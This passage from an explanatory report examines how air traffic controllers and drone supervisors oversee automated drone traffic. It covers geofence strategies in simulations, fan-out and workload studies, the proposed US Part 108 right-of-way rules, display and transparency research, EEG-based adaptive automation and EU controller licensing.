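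But the comparison is weak, because if strategy made no difference, chance would produce a result this favourable to the passive controllers about one time in 12. Of the 120 possible groups of three from the ten controllers, ten had no more than one loss in total. The comparison is even weaker if only the four losses below 600 metres count. Three active controllers caused all four, and the other four active controllers had none, the same as the three passive controllers.

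The controllers also chose their own strategies, which the team classified afterwards. A naturally cautious controller may close large areas and also watch more carefully. Experience could matter too, since two of the ten had never held a tower rating. The results by strategy do not account for caution or experience.

The instructions probably made controllers more likely to choose the active strategy. The written briefing described geofences mainly as a tool for segregation, but it also instructed controllers to minimise disruption to drones, especially urgent ones. Closing a large area is more disruptive than steering one drone. One controller who used the active strategy said they would have preferred the passive one but wanted to keep the drones efficient. Seven out of ten is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many controllers would steer drones if their instructions put safety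 first.

The active strategy also lacked an obvious tool, the order to reroute a drone, which controllers in Valencia used extensively. The Rotterdam controllers had to steer drones indirectly with geofences, and the software often chose a different route from the one they intended. The experiment shows that steering drones with geofences is risky, but not that steering them with direct route instructions would be.

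Janisch writes that the passive strategy often hindered drone missions and in many cases meant that flights near the airport had to be abandoned. The team compared delays between the two separation rules but did not report them by strategy, so readers cannot tell how much drone traffic the passive controllers gave up to avoid losses.

### What the simulation left out

The number of losses cannot be used to predict how often they would happen at a real airport, because the simulation made the job harder in some ways and easier in others.

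Controllers could not direct the crewed aircraft. In a real tower, they could hold a departure on the ground, ask a helicopter pilot to wait or break off a landing. These are the methods they know best, and any of them could have prevented a loss. Text messages also replaced the radio, over which controllers normally hear when an aircraft is about to depart. One loss happened mainly because a controller had trouble working this out from the messages.

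The drone software detected conflicts with crewed aircraft and displayed them, but left the controller to resolve them all. The simulation left out the traffic information that U-space relies on to keep drones clear of crewed aircraft, so the controller was the only safeguard. The team designed it this way to see how controllers would use geofences, but in a working system some of the 17 conflicts might never have reached a controller.

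It also means the participants were not really on the loop for conflicts between drones and crewed aircraft. They had to solve each conflict themselves, and the software chose only the drone's exact route. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a controller would notice if software that normally keeps drones clear failed to do so.

Other simplifications made the job easier. The participants had no pilots to talk to and no window to look out of, so they could give the drones their full attention. Drones responded to geofences and orders instantly, without waiting for a provider or operator to pass them on. The runs were too short for boredom to be a serious problem. Janisch also suspects that some controllers played with the display more than they would have in a full tower simulation, where mistakes would have had more obvious consequences.

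The two controllers in Valencia steered drones less when they were busy, so real tower work, with crewed traffic to direct, might reduce the use of the active strategy. It would also give controllers less time to correct mistakes and more chances to forget a geofence.

### Who should manage the drone airspace

Nine of the ten controllers said the job needed a separate airspace manager. They had tried only part of that job, because none of them had directed crewed aircraft at the same time. In the later trials, Teutsch and colleagues also found that a manager gives the controller little relief when a change comes at short notice, which is when most of the difficulties in this experiment arose.

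Janisch nevertheless recommends a separate manager, trained to use the passive strategy by default and to give orders to individual drones only when a conflict is imminent. Janisch also proposes a fixed airspace layout that keeps drones off the standard routes of crewed aircraft, so the manager would move the boundary mainly for unusual flights such as ambulance helicopters.

Janisch proposes that the drone traffic system or the drone's operator be responsible for moving the drone when it is already in conflict with a crewed aircraft, under rules that make its response predictable. The controller could then concentrate on getting the crewed aircraft out of the way. This proposal goes beyond the experiments, which did not test software that avoids crewed aircraft.

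*Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation* proposes a follow-up in which the researchers tell participants which strategy to use and when. If each controller used both strategies, in random order, differences in caution and experience between controllers would affect the comparison much less. The researchers would also have to report the delays and abandoned missions for each strategy, since a controller could avoid every loss of separation by closing the whole control zone to drones.

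## One person supervising many drones

About 20 drones were enough to keep the controllers in Janisch's last simulation busy, because most of the controllers steered drones one at a time. A drone supervisor, who works for the company that operates the drones, may have several times as many in the air and cannot steer them. Software assigns the deliveries and flies the routes while the supervisor watches and steps in if necessary, so the job is on the loop from the start. The number of drones per supervisor affects the cost of each delivery. It also matters to controllers, who would have to contact the supervisor if a drone were in the wrong place.

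### Fan-out

Fan-out, a term from research on ground robots, is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely operate without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it when it needs attention.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for ten minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can attend to 20 other drones (600 seconds ÷ 30 seconds) while the first flies alone, for a total of 21.

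Twenty-one drones is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no free time and assumes that no two drones need attention at once. Waiting times lower this limit. A supervisor first has to find the drone on the display and work out what it is doing. If that takes 20 seconds, each intervention takes 50 seconds, and fan-out falls to 600 ÷ 50 + 1 = 13.

Drones also have to queue when several need help at once. The table gives the results of a standard queueing model, assuming that drones need help at random moments and that interventions vary in length around an average of 30 seconds:

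| Drones per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 13 | 59% | 31 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds |

A company that wanted to keep the average wait below 30 seconds could give each supervisor 12 drones. A 30-second wait is acceptable for a drone circling over a field, but not for one drifting towards an approach path.

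These calculations assume that each drone's problems are independent of the others', which is wrong for weather and crewed aircraft passing through. If a storm causes all 21 drones to need 30 seconds of attention at once, the last one waits ten minutes. If the cause is instead a helicopter flying at 100 knots, it will have travelled 31 kilometres before the supervisor gets to the last drone.

The fan-out formula is also unreliable when each drone needs little individual attention. A supervisor who can stop the whole fleet with one command takes no longer to stop 100 drones than 21. If a drone needs 30 seconds of help only once in ten hours, the formula gives a fan-out of 1,201, but this doesn't show whether anyone could follow that many flights over a city.

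### Six supervisors and up to 96 drones

Delivery drones are already close to that extreme. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that Oregon State University ran with the drone delivery company Wing. Seven Wing supervisors took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had supervised drones for about three years on average.

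Each supervisor sat at two screens, one showing Wing's drones and a short coded weather report. The other showed live crewed traffic around Dallas and Fort Worth, using the positions that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). The simulated drones served an area of 37 by 20 miles. Wing's supervisors can intervene only by pausing the system, which stops new departures but lets drones already in the air finish their deliveries, or by ordering a drone to land immediately. Landing orders are very rare, and the researchers left them out.

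All six supervisors completed two one-hour runs on the same day. In the first run, three supervisors averaged 27 drones in the air from 10 bases, and the other three averaged 31 from 24 bases. In the second, all six averaged 76 drones from 24 bases, with a peak of 96. Each run alternated ten-minute periods of normal traffic with three events: one crewed aircraft near the drones, then two at once, and finally a change to bad weather. The researchers designed the encounters with crewed aircraft to require monitoring but no pause, while the bad weather did require a pause.

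The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. On their scale, a score of 20 to 59 is normal and 60 or more is overload. They also asked the supervisors to rate their own workload.

| Measure | 27 drones, 10 bases | 31 drones, 24 bases | 76 drones, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload predicted by a model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
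| Workload estimated from sensors | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Workload rated by the supervisors | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| Correct answers to awareness questions | 93% | 93% | 96% |

The prediction was far too high, even though the model already assumed that extra drones add less and less work:

workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

Under this formula, going from 30 to 76 drones raises monitoring workload by 17%. If workload were proportional to the number of drones, it would rise by 153%. The sensors detected no rise. The supervisors' own ratings were close to 14, the lowest possible score, which corresponds to an answer of one out of seven.

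Eye tracking suggests that the number of drones made so little difference because the supervisors mainly watched crewed traffic. Of all their glances at the displays, 67% went to crewed traffic and 29% to Wing's drones. They left the drones to the software and looked for aircraft that might force them to pause deliveries. That work depends on how much crewed traffic passes through the area, which does not change when Wing launches more drones.

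### The weather change that supervisors missed

In each ten-minute period, the researchers asked which crewed aircraft was behaving most erratically and, at two later moments, whether the supervisor expected the system's status to change. The table shows good situation awareness on average, with percentages that correspond to 12 wrong answers out of 216, but all 12 came during the encounter with two aircraft or after the weather changed.

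Three of the errors happened when two crewed aircraft were nearby, and one supervisor made the same mistake in both runs. The other nine errors involved the weather. In the runs with fewer drones, the wind in the coded report rose from 12 to 22 knots about two minutes into the last period. More than two minutes later, four of the six supervisors had apparently not reacted, and three still hadn't after almost six minutes.

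A change in the weather was the only event that required the supervisors to act. Nine of their 24 answers about the system's status during those periods were wrong. Seven of these errors came from the first run and two from the second, when the supervisors had more drones but had already been through one weather change. The researchers could not manipulate Wing's normal weather tools, so they used text on a slide instead, and better displays might have prevented some of the errors. The result still fits the earlier evidence on vigilance, since people with little to do missed a rare change in a place where they seldom looked.

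Six participants are too few to support the claim by Adams and colleagues that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms performance. All six did the run with 76 drones second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload. The number of drones in that run was also about 90 in one week of the study and about 62 in the other, and the researchers could not find out why. During the encounter with two aircraft, workload rose slightly with more drones, though it stayed far below overload.

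The results are more convincing as a description of one system working normally. When no drone needs individual help, doubling the fleet adds little work. Fan-out would predict the same, because neglect time is then almost unlimited. But no drone failed or strayed in these runs, and the supervisors did not have to talk to staff at the bases. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to look for conditions that impair performance, such as larger or more varied areas.

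### Understanding a hazard around one drone

A supervisor who has to deal with a particular drone must quickly understand what is around it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, the October 2026 study that used self-ratings of awareness, compared this task for a ground vehicle and a drone. The participants were 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University in England.

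In each trial, the participant monitored a simulated ground vehicle or drone, which travelled alone for about ten seconds before up to three others converged on it at 15 metres a second from roughly 50 metres away. The participant then reported how many there were, where they had come from and in what order. The ground vehicle had eight possible hazards around it, all at the same level, while the drone had 14 spread over three heights. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated at a different spot on the body for each hazard's position, or both. Each person did three trials with each combination of vehicle and display, 18 in all.

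With cameras alone, participants rated their awareness at an average of 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone, and workload was about 15% higher with the drone. The vest raised awareness of hazards around the drone to 21.5, with or without the cameras, and did not significantly change workload.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* reports only ratings, so it is unclear whether the vest helped people identify hazards correctly or only made them more confident. The drone also had more possible hazards than the ground vehicle, so height was not the only difference between them. Participants watched one vehicle, so the experiment did not test whether someone can pick out the right drone among 76. Still, the results are a reason for caution in applying fan-out figures from ground robots to drones. If a drone's surroundings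 take longer to understand, each intervention takes longer, and the supervisor can handle fewer drones.

### The supervisor's role in the proposed US rules

US rules do not yet define a separate role for someone who supervises a fleet. Under Part 107, the drone rules in force since 2016, a certified remote pilot must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, mostly below 400 feet.

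According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies with larger or riskier operations would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and staff training, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. This report calls flight coordinators drone supervisors. Neither role would require a pilot certificate, whereas all the supervisors in the Wing study held one under Part 107. The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per person. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, which is sensible given how much the workload depends on the software.

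Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation rather than fly the drones by hand. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected to this because it removes human intervention as a safety backstop. The FAA, quoted by DroneXL (2025), argues that the industry already relies more on technology than on people to keep flights safe. Both positions have some merit. One person could not fly dozens of drones by hand, so manual control would be a backstop for one drone at most. But a supervisor who can only pause departures or land a drone has no good option when the drone is over a motorway.

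### Who gives way

The proposal's right-of-way rule has been more controversial. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a drone flying under Part 108 would have right of way over a crewed aircraft except in four cases:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative.
- The encounter is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports.
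- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter is over one of the most densely populated areas.

This differs from Janisch's concept, in which drones always give way. Suppose a helicopter without ADS-B is inspecting a power line in open country. Its pilot would have to give way to a delivery drone that may be too small to see in time. A drone supervisor who relied on an ADS-B display, like Wing's supervisors, would not know about the helicopter either. The FAA proposed requiring drones to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, but only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

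Smaller airports with a control tower are a borderline case. They usually lie in Class D airspace, which is not among the exceptions. About half of all drone operations in controlled airspace in 2022 took place in Class D, according to the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025). Drones would not be allowed to interfere with traffic patterns at any airport, which would protect aircraft circling to land. But a controller there might also be talking to the pilot of an aircraft just passing through without ADS-B, and that pilot could have to give way to a drone.

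The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. Many commenters saw practical problems in making crewed aircraft yield, and some warned that rules that vary by location would cause confusion. Daleo reported in *Flying* magazine that pilots' groups, including the Air Line Pilots Association, fear the proposal increases the risk to crewed aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks to ask about right of way and about cheaper devices that could substitute for ADS-B. It had considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but was concerned about the cost.

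By law, the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. It had not done so by 3 December, when AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule had been under review since 10 July at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. The right-of-way rule could still change.

### When supervisor and controller act on the same conflict

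A right-of-way rule determines which aircraft should move, but several people and machines may be able to act. Suppose a helicopter and a drone near a small airport are three kilometres apart and closing at 60 metres a second, so they would meet in 50 seconds. The controller can tell the helicopter pilot to turn, the drone's software can turn the drone, and the supervisor can order the drone to land. Pausing the fleet would not help, because this drone is already in the air.

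If the controller sends the helicopter north just as the software turns the drone north, the two manoeuvres cancel each other out. De Rooij described the same danger for airliners in mixed conflicts. The controller and the supervisor could also each leave the problem to the other. A conversation could prevent both mistakes, but assessing and discussing a request took one to two minutes in the Rotterdam simulation by Teutsch and colleagues, and the helicopter and the drone would have met by then.

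For conflicts this close, the division of work has to be settled in advance. Under Janisch's proposal, the drone side is responsible for moving the drone predictably, and the controller for moving the crewed aircraft. The supervisor would then mainly check that the drone has responded and deal with the consequences, such as a drone that has landed in a car park. Part 108 as proposed would be harder to apply in 50 seconds, because the controller might first have to find out whether the helicopter is broadcasting its position.

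With more notice, the supervisor can do more. If police helicopters need the airspace over a motorway accident in ten minutes, the controller can ask the supervisor to pause departures. But the controller and supervisor may understand "paused" differently. At Wing, it means that no more drones will take off, while those already in the air continue their deliveries. A controller could take it to mean that the area is clear, which would be a form of mode confusion. The supervisor would have to report separately when the last drone has left.

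The number of calls could also become a problem. A supervisor covering an area as large as the one in the Wing study would deal with several control towers, and each tower might have several drone companies nearby. If a helicopter's route crosses the areas of three companies and each call takes one minute, the controller spends three minutes on the phone. U-space avoids most of these calls because the controller changes the boundary once and the providers pass the change on to every operator.

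The low workload in the Wing study does not include this coordination. The coordination would also be heaviest when the supervisor and the controller are already busy, since a thunderstorm that makes a supervisor pause the fleet also makes pilots ask the controller for new routes. A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to AVweb.

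## Displays and adaptive automation that keep the controller involved

When there is no time to call a drone supervisor, the controller has to rely on their own display and their own picture of the traffic. Researchers have proposed four main ways to improve that picture or keep the controller active:

| Remedy | What goes in | What the controller sees or does | Problem it addresses | Problem it can cause |
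|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological display | Battery charge, wind, mission area, ground risk | Sees where each drone can still go | A drone's response is hard to predict | An area looks safe because the display leaves out a limit |
| Transparency | The routing software's goals, predictions and search | Sees why the software chose a route | The controller sees a turn but does not understand it | Explanations take time to read and can lead to over-trust |
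| Voluntary checking tool | Positions and speeds of two aircraft | Measures how close they will come | The controller cannot verify the software's answer | The controller doesn't use the tool, or doesn't know which answer to believe |
| Adaptive automation | Traffic, performance or physiological signals | Takes tasks back or gives them up | Too little or too much work | Tasks change hands at a bad moment or unnoticed |

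Researchers have tested ecological displays and transparency in simulations of mixed drone and crewed traffic, including one display that also served as a checking tool. The main evidence on adaptive automation driven by physiological signals comes only from crewed traffic.

### Showing where a drone can go

An ecological display shows the limits that any action has to respect and leaves the choice to the controller, whereas a conventional decision aid recommends an action, such as sending a drone north. The ecological display can also help the controller supervise the software by showing whether a route it has chosen stays within those limits.

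To decide which limits to show, designers use the abstraction hierarchy, a method from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen that describes a system at five levels. Janisch used it to design the tower display. For a drone carrying a blood sample to a hospital, the levels might be:

- Purpose: deliver the sample on time without endangering aircraft or people on the ground.
- Principles: the flight must not need more energy than the battery holds, and the drone must keep its distance from other aircraft.
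- Functions: finding a route, holding and landing.
- Equipment: the battery, motors and navigation system, and what each can do.
- Physical details: the drone's position, the wind, the houses below and the shape of any geofence.

Each level explains why the level below it matters and depends on that lower level to work. For example, when the controller switches on a geofence, a drone may circle instead of flying around it because the detour would take more energy than its battery has left. The link between detour and energy belongs to the level of principles, and the drone's position and battery charge alone don't show it. An ecological display draws this relationship on the map.

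A simplified calculation shows why this helps. In still air, the points a drone can pass through and still reach its destination form an ellipse. Halfway along the direct route, the room for a detour on either side is:

room on each side = ½ × √(distance the battery allows² − direct distance²)

If the hospital is 6 kilometres away and the battery allows 9 kilometres of flight, the drone can detour up to about 3.4 kilometres to either side of the direct route. If the battery allows only 7.2 kilometres, it can detour up to 2.0 kilometres. A 20% drop in range therefore removes about 40% of the room for a detour, which a controller could hardly guess from a battery percentage.

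Other limits can restrict a drone more than its battery does, such as the mission area of a drone inspecting a railway. Janisch also models the risk to people on the ground, which can affect a drone's route near populated areas.

An ecological display can mislead if it leaves out a limit. Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Joint Cognitive System for 4D Trajectory Management*, tested such a display for en-route traffic without drones. When a participant selected an aircraft, a light area showed where they could add a turning point without causing a conflict or a delay, and a dark area showed where they could not. But the dark area did not account for restricted airspace, so participants had to check for it themselves.

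The fourteen participants were controllers, other air traffic specialists and doctoral students. They handled 2,232 flights in two experiments, with two losses of separation and two intrusions into restricted airspace. These incident counts are low, but the traffic was light, with about eight aircraft at a time, and the experiments did not compare the display with an ordinary one.

Janisch's simulations with tower controllers also lacked such a comparison. Seeing the limits helped controllers understand how drones responded to geofences, but losses of separation still occurred, partly, according to Janisch, because the software's decisions were unpredictable. The display showed where a drone could go, but controllers also needed to know where the software would send it and why.

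### Explaining why the software chose a route

A display can make automation more transparent in two ways. It can show information about the traffic, such as how close a drone will come to an airliner on its new route (operational transparency). It can also show how the software works, such as which other routes it examined and how it compared them (engineering transparency).

Zou and Borst (2023), in *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, asked 12 controllers and 12 drone operators what information they would want when supervising drones near Rotterdam. Participants rated 20 items for three situations: a single drone, a drone that the software could not find a route for, and several drones at once.

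Both groups found operational information more useful than engineering information. Engineering information became more useful when the software failed, because participants wanted to know what had gone wrong. Participants worried about having too much to read when there were several drones.

The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and Zou and Borst suggest that one design could suit both. However, with only 12 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. In the comments, drone operators liked to see the probability of a loss of separation, but one controller objected that controllers do not work with probabilities. Nobody used a working display, so the survey recorded only what people expected to need.

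*Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) describes a later simulation that measured what participants looked at while supervising traffic around Rotterdam airport. The participants were 16 drone experts and drone traffic researchers from Delft. Each completed eight five-minute runs, with either 8 drones and 3 crewed aircraft or 16 drones and 4 crewed aircraft. The software rerouted drones around the crewed aircraft, but in half of the runs it failed to find a route for one drone. Participants could then take control of that drone and steer or land it.

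Participants could use eight buttons to switch different kinds of information on and off. They relied most on the predicted closest point between a drone and a crewed aircraft, and many switched it on at the start of a run. When the software failed, they also looked at how far the drone could still fly and which areas the software had searched. They opened the step-by-step replay of the search in only 8 of the 128 runs.

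Some participants did not understand why the software could not reroute a drone until they noticed a new aircraft crossing its path. A text message had announced the aircraft, but participants often overlooked these messages because they were watching the map. Zou concludes that highlighting such changes on the map may be more useful than explaining the software's search for a new route.

In the simpler traffic, 15 of the 16 participants found a route for the stranded drone. In the denser traffic, where the drone was in conflict with two crewed aircraft, 11 or 12 did so, depending on the routing method. Some participants repeatedly took control and handed the drone back, hoping the software would now find a route. Zou suggests that the software keep searching and notify the supervisor when it finds one, so that the supervisor can take the absence of a message to mean that it hasn't found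 a route yet.

These results do not show that transparency made supervision safer, because every participant had the same eight buttons. The participants also had no crewed aircraft to direct. A tower controller talking to pilots would have less time to look through eight kinds of information.

### When explanations slow people down or mislead them

The earlier research that Zou reviews has mixed results on whether explanations slow decisions. In some studies transparency left decision times unchanged or shortened them, while in others people took longer because they had more to process. In an experiment by Hurter and colleagues, air traffic controllers preferred little transparency because of time pressure.

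Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. Zou cites studies in which people given more information became more confident whether or not they were right, and others in which they became more inclined to agree with the automation. A correct explanation of why a route is the fastest may still distract the controller from an aircraft missing from the software's data.

In *Automate to illuminate*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austro Control argues that controllers who cannot see the reason for a recommendation will either under-use the tool or over-trust it. Trampitsch-Vink wants automation to show its assumptions and how reliable its data are, for example when a radar is degraded. This information helps controllers judge when to trust the software.

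More detail does not always improve understanding either. In another of Zou's experiments, people generally understood routing software better when they saw more of how it worked. But if the software did something unexpected that the extra detail did not explain, they could end up more confused than they would have been without the detail.

The drone simulation shows how people might misread such detail. One of its two routing methods tried random points and drew the safe connections between them as a branching tree. Ten participants preferred this method, and some said the tree suggested where to look for a route when the software failed. But the software stopped after at most 200 points, so an empty part of the map could mean that the way was blocked or that the software had tried few points there.

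### Letting people check for themselves

A checking tool lets the controller test the software's answer without working out how the software reached it. On a tower display, for example, the controller could draw a line between a drone and an airliner to see how close they will come. If they will come too close and the software has done nothing, it may have missed a conflict.

With the tool, people supervising the automation raised fewer false alarms and intervened faster when the automation failed. They were still slower than people who detected conflicts by hand, even though both groups started using the tool on the conflict at about the same time. Bowden and colleagues suggest that the supervisors lost time deciding whether to believe the tool or the automation, which had been right every time before.

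A tower display could reduce this hesitation by showing the controller in advance what to do when the two disagree, for example to keep the drone clear of the approach until someone has found the error. The checking tool also has to be independent enough of the routing software to catch its errors. If both use the same wrong position for a drone, both will show its route as safe.

Zou's closest-point display worked as a checking tool for drones, and participants used it often, but they knew that failures would occur and had no other job. A controller who has seen no failure for months may become complacent and stop using a voluntary tool, even though the tool is meant to counter complacency. An automatic alert avoids this problem, but controllers may then rely on it when it misses something, as happened in four of the losses of separation in Janisch's last simulation.

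### Returning work when vigilance falls

Adaptive automation changes how tasks are divided between the controller and the software during operation. The change can depend on traffic, the controller's performance or physiological signals. In a tower, for example, the software might take over drone crossings when many airliners are due and return them to the controller when traffic is light.

Adaptive automation triggered by the controller's performance reacts only after that performance has started to decline, and it has little to measure when the controller is mostly monitoring. Physiological signals could in principle reveal a problem earlier.

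In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), 14 professional Italian controllers supervised arrivals and departures based on traffic at Munich. The set-up closely matches that of the controller experiment by Sebastiani and colleagues, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

The system used EEG recordings of the controller's brain activity to calculate a vigilance index, normally between 0 and 1. Every five minutes, it reduced the automation if vigilance had mostly been low and restored full automation if vigilance had mostly been high.

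With full automation, the software accepted new aircraft and resolved predicted conflicts. With reduced automation, the controller had to do both, and the sector became larger. The display highlighted aircraft in a predicted conflict and asked the controller questions about the traffic. It also used eye tracking to highlight any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles (30 seconds at 180 knots) since the controller last looked at it.

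Each controller worked through two 45-minute runs, one with full automation throughout and one with adaptive automation, in random order:

| Measure | Full automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance index | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in the index from the first to the last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
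| Overall workload on NASA-TLX | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the average index, the time at low vigilance and the eye fixations were statistically significant, but the difference in workload was not. Di Flumeri and colleagues conclude that adaptive automation counteracted the loss of vigilance.

This is early evidence that giving controllers more to do changes their brain signals, but it does not show that they would handle a failure better. Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance, because full automation left the controllers nothing to do, and the questionnaires on workload and mind wandering showed no significant differences. Yet they write in their summary that performance and subjective measures confirmed the result.

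The same index triggered the changes and measured their success. Like Sebastiani and colleagues, the researchers had calibrated it by treating an early period with questions about the traffic as high vigilance. Reduced automation brought back similar questions, so the index may have risen partly because the situation resembled that early period.

The eye-tracking results are independent of the index but hard to interpret. The researchers had planned to treat more fixations per second as a sign of vigilance, but found fewer with adaptive automation. They then argued that fewer, longer looks could mean more careful processing. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive run, but when automation was reduced they had to accept each one by hand, which gave them a reason to look.

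The experiment also cannot show whether EEG is necessary. Di Flumeri and colleagues point out that they did not include a run in which the automation changed at random times. A simple schedule that gives every controller some manual work each half hour might have a similar effect, without any sensors.

### Newer systems in 2025 and 2026

The closest successor is CODA, whose triggers include an estimate of the controller's mental state. Its final validation raised it from level 1 to level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, so it is still far from operational use.

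*DMG-GCN* presents a program intended to improve estimates of controllers' workload from EEG, and describes fast, accurate estimates as a prerequisite for adapting automation in real time. The need to recalibrate EEG systems frequently may also limit their use at work, according to *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*. Di Flumeri and colleagues needed a 15-minute calibration run for each controller before the main test.

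Austro Control already uses a less invasive approach. In the interview with CANSO, Trampitsch-Vink says that the company calculates performance and fatigue risk from live data to improve staffing and sector management. Such indicators can draw on traffic complexity, time since the last break and time of day. This approach changes who is working and how much traffic each controller gets, rather than switching a controller's automation mid-task.

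Eye tracking could also help direct the controller's attention without changing how tasks are divided between the controller and the automation. In *The Automation Evolves*, Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues propose a workstation for en-route controllers that tracks where the controller is looking and guides their attention to important events. In a tower, such a system could highlight a drone near the approach that the controller has not looked at recently. This would help a controller who is alert but focused on the airliners. Gerdes and colleagues describe a design but do not report a test of it.

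### False triggers and surprise changes of task

Even an accurate trigger will often be wrong at some point during a shift. Di Flumeri and colleagues tested a system that had eight chances to change the automation in a 45-minute run. If each decision had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 57% of runs would contain at least one error.

Returning tasks to an alert controller does little harm when traffic is light. But a system that misclassified overload as drowsiness, an error Aich and colleagues warn about, would give more work to a controller who already had too much. One safeguard would be to return tasks only when traffic is also light.

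Reviewing vigilance every five minutes also slows the response to a lapse. An airliner at 140 knots flies more than 21 kilometres in that time. Shorter intervals would catch lapses sooner, but each decision would be based on less data, and tasks could switch between the controller and the automation more often.

A correctly triggered change in automation level can still cause mode confusion. In the Italian experiment, the software resolved predicted conflicts under full automation, but under reduced automation it only highlighted them up to 60 seconds ahead. A controller who had missed the change might wait for the software to act. The change also came just after the system had classified the controller as inattentive, when they were most likely to miss it.

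For mixed traffic, designers could limit the harm from a missed handover by having the automation return only tasks where doing nothing is safe. If a drone has to wait outside the approach until the controller approves its crossing, a controller who misses the handover only delays the drone. If the controller instead has to stop each drone from crossing, the same mistake could put a drone in front of an airliner.

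Designers could also let the controller decide when the division of work or the display changes. Zou chose buttons over automatic changes partly to avoid surprises. But a controller whose attention has lapsed may not notice the need to take work back, so this option is least reliable in the situation physiological triggers are meant to address.

### Privacy and staff acceptance

Sensors that track a controller's vigilance also create a record of it. After an incident, an investigator might want to know whether measured vigilance was low, and an employer could use months of readings to compare staff. Heart-rate data could also reveal a medical condition. A provider could reduce these risks by using the signals only to adapt the automation and then deleting them, but investigators would lose evidence about why the automation changed.

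Controllers may resist new automation even when it doesn't monitor them. In the experiments by Klomp and colleagues, controllers rated the ecological display less acceptable than the other specialists did, and students rated it most acceptable. Acceptance was also lower in the second experiment, where participants could ask the computer for a solution. Each experiment included only four controllers, so these results are a weak basis for predicting how a whole workforce would react.

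Trampitsch-Vink acknowledges that automation raises concerns among staff, and calls for transparent policies, clear limits on use and involving controllers in the design. For physiological monitoring, those limits would have to cover who can see the readings and whether a controller can refuse to wear the sensors. The Italian experiment offers little guidance on whether controllers would agree to be monitored at work, because its questionnaires covered workload and mind wandering instead, and participants learned the study's actual purpose only afterwards.

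## Competence, training and licensing for supervisors

New displays and tools help controllers only if they know how to use them and can still direct traffic manually when the software fails. European licensing rules specify in detail how controllers learn to direct traffic and stay in practice, but the latest amendment adds no requirements for supervising a drone traffic system.

### How a controller qualifies

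Regulation (EU) 2015/340 governs controllers' licences in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) amended it, and most of the changes apply from 1 January 2029.

Trainees start with basic training at a certified school, then train for a rating for the type of control they will provide. One rating covers aerodromes. Approach and en-route control have two each, one for work with radar or other surveillance equipment and one for work without it. Trainees must score at least 75% in the written exams and pass practical assessments, mostly on a simulator. They can then get a student licence if they are at least 18, have a medical certificate and speak the required languages well enough.

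They finish their training at the unit where they will work, directing live traffic under an instructor until an assessor is satisfied. Their full licence carries a unit endorsement for particular sectors or positions, so a tower controller from Rotterdam would need another course before working in Valencia. In Singapore, which has its own rules, training takes about a year and a half, including four months of introductory classes and six months on simulators, according to The Straits Times' *Behind every flight*.

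From 2029, European schools must use competency-based training, the preferred approach of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Schools adapt ICAO's competency framework and assess at least ten competencies at the end of rating training. These include situational awareness, separation and conflict resolution, workload management, and the management of non-routine situations. Assessors must observe a trainee several times in different contexts, and the trainee must show all the competencies together. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2026/004/R* (2026), issued in June 2026, sets out new guidance for these rules. The French civil aviation school, ENAC (2026), is already reorganising its practical training under the CAP 2029 programme.

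### How controllers stay in practice

Every provider of air traffic services has a unit competence scheme, which the national authority approves. Under the amended regulation, a controller may not go more than 90 days without working under an endorsement. They must also work a minimum number of hours, which the provider proposes, over a period of up to 12 months. Someone who has not used a rating for four years needs an assessment before they can start on-the-job training again.

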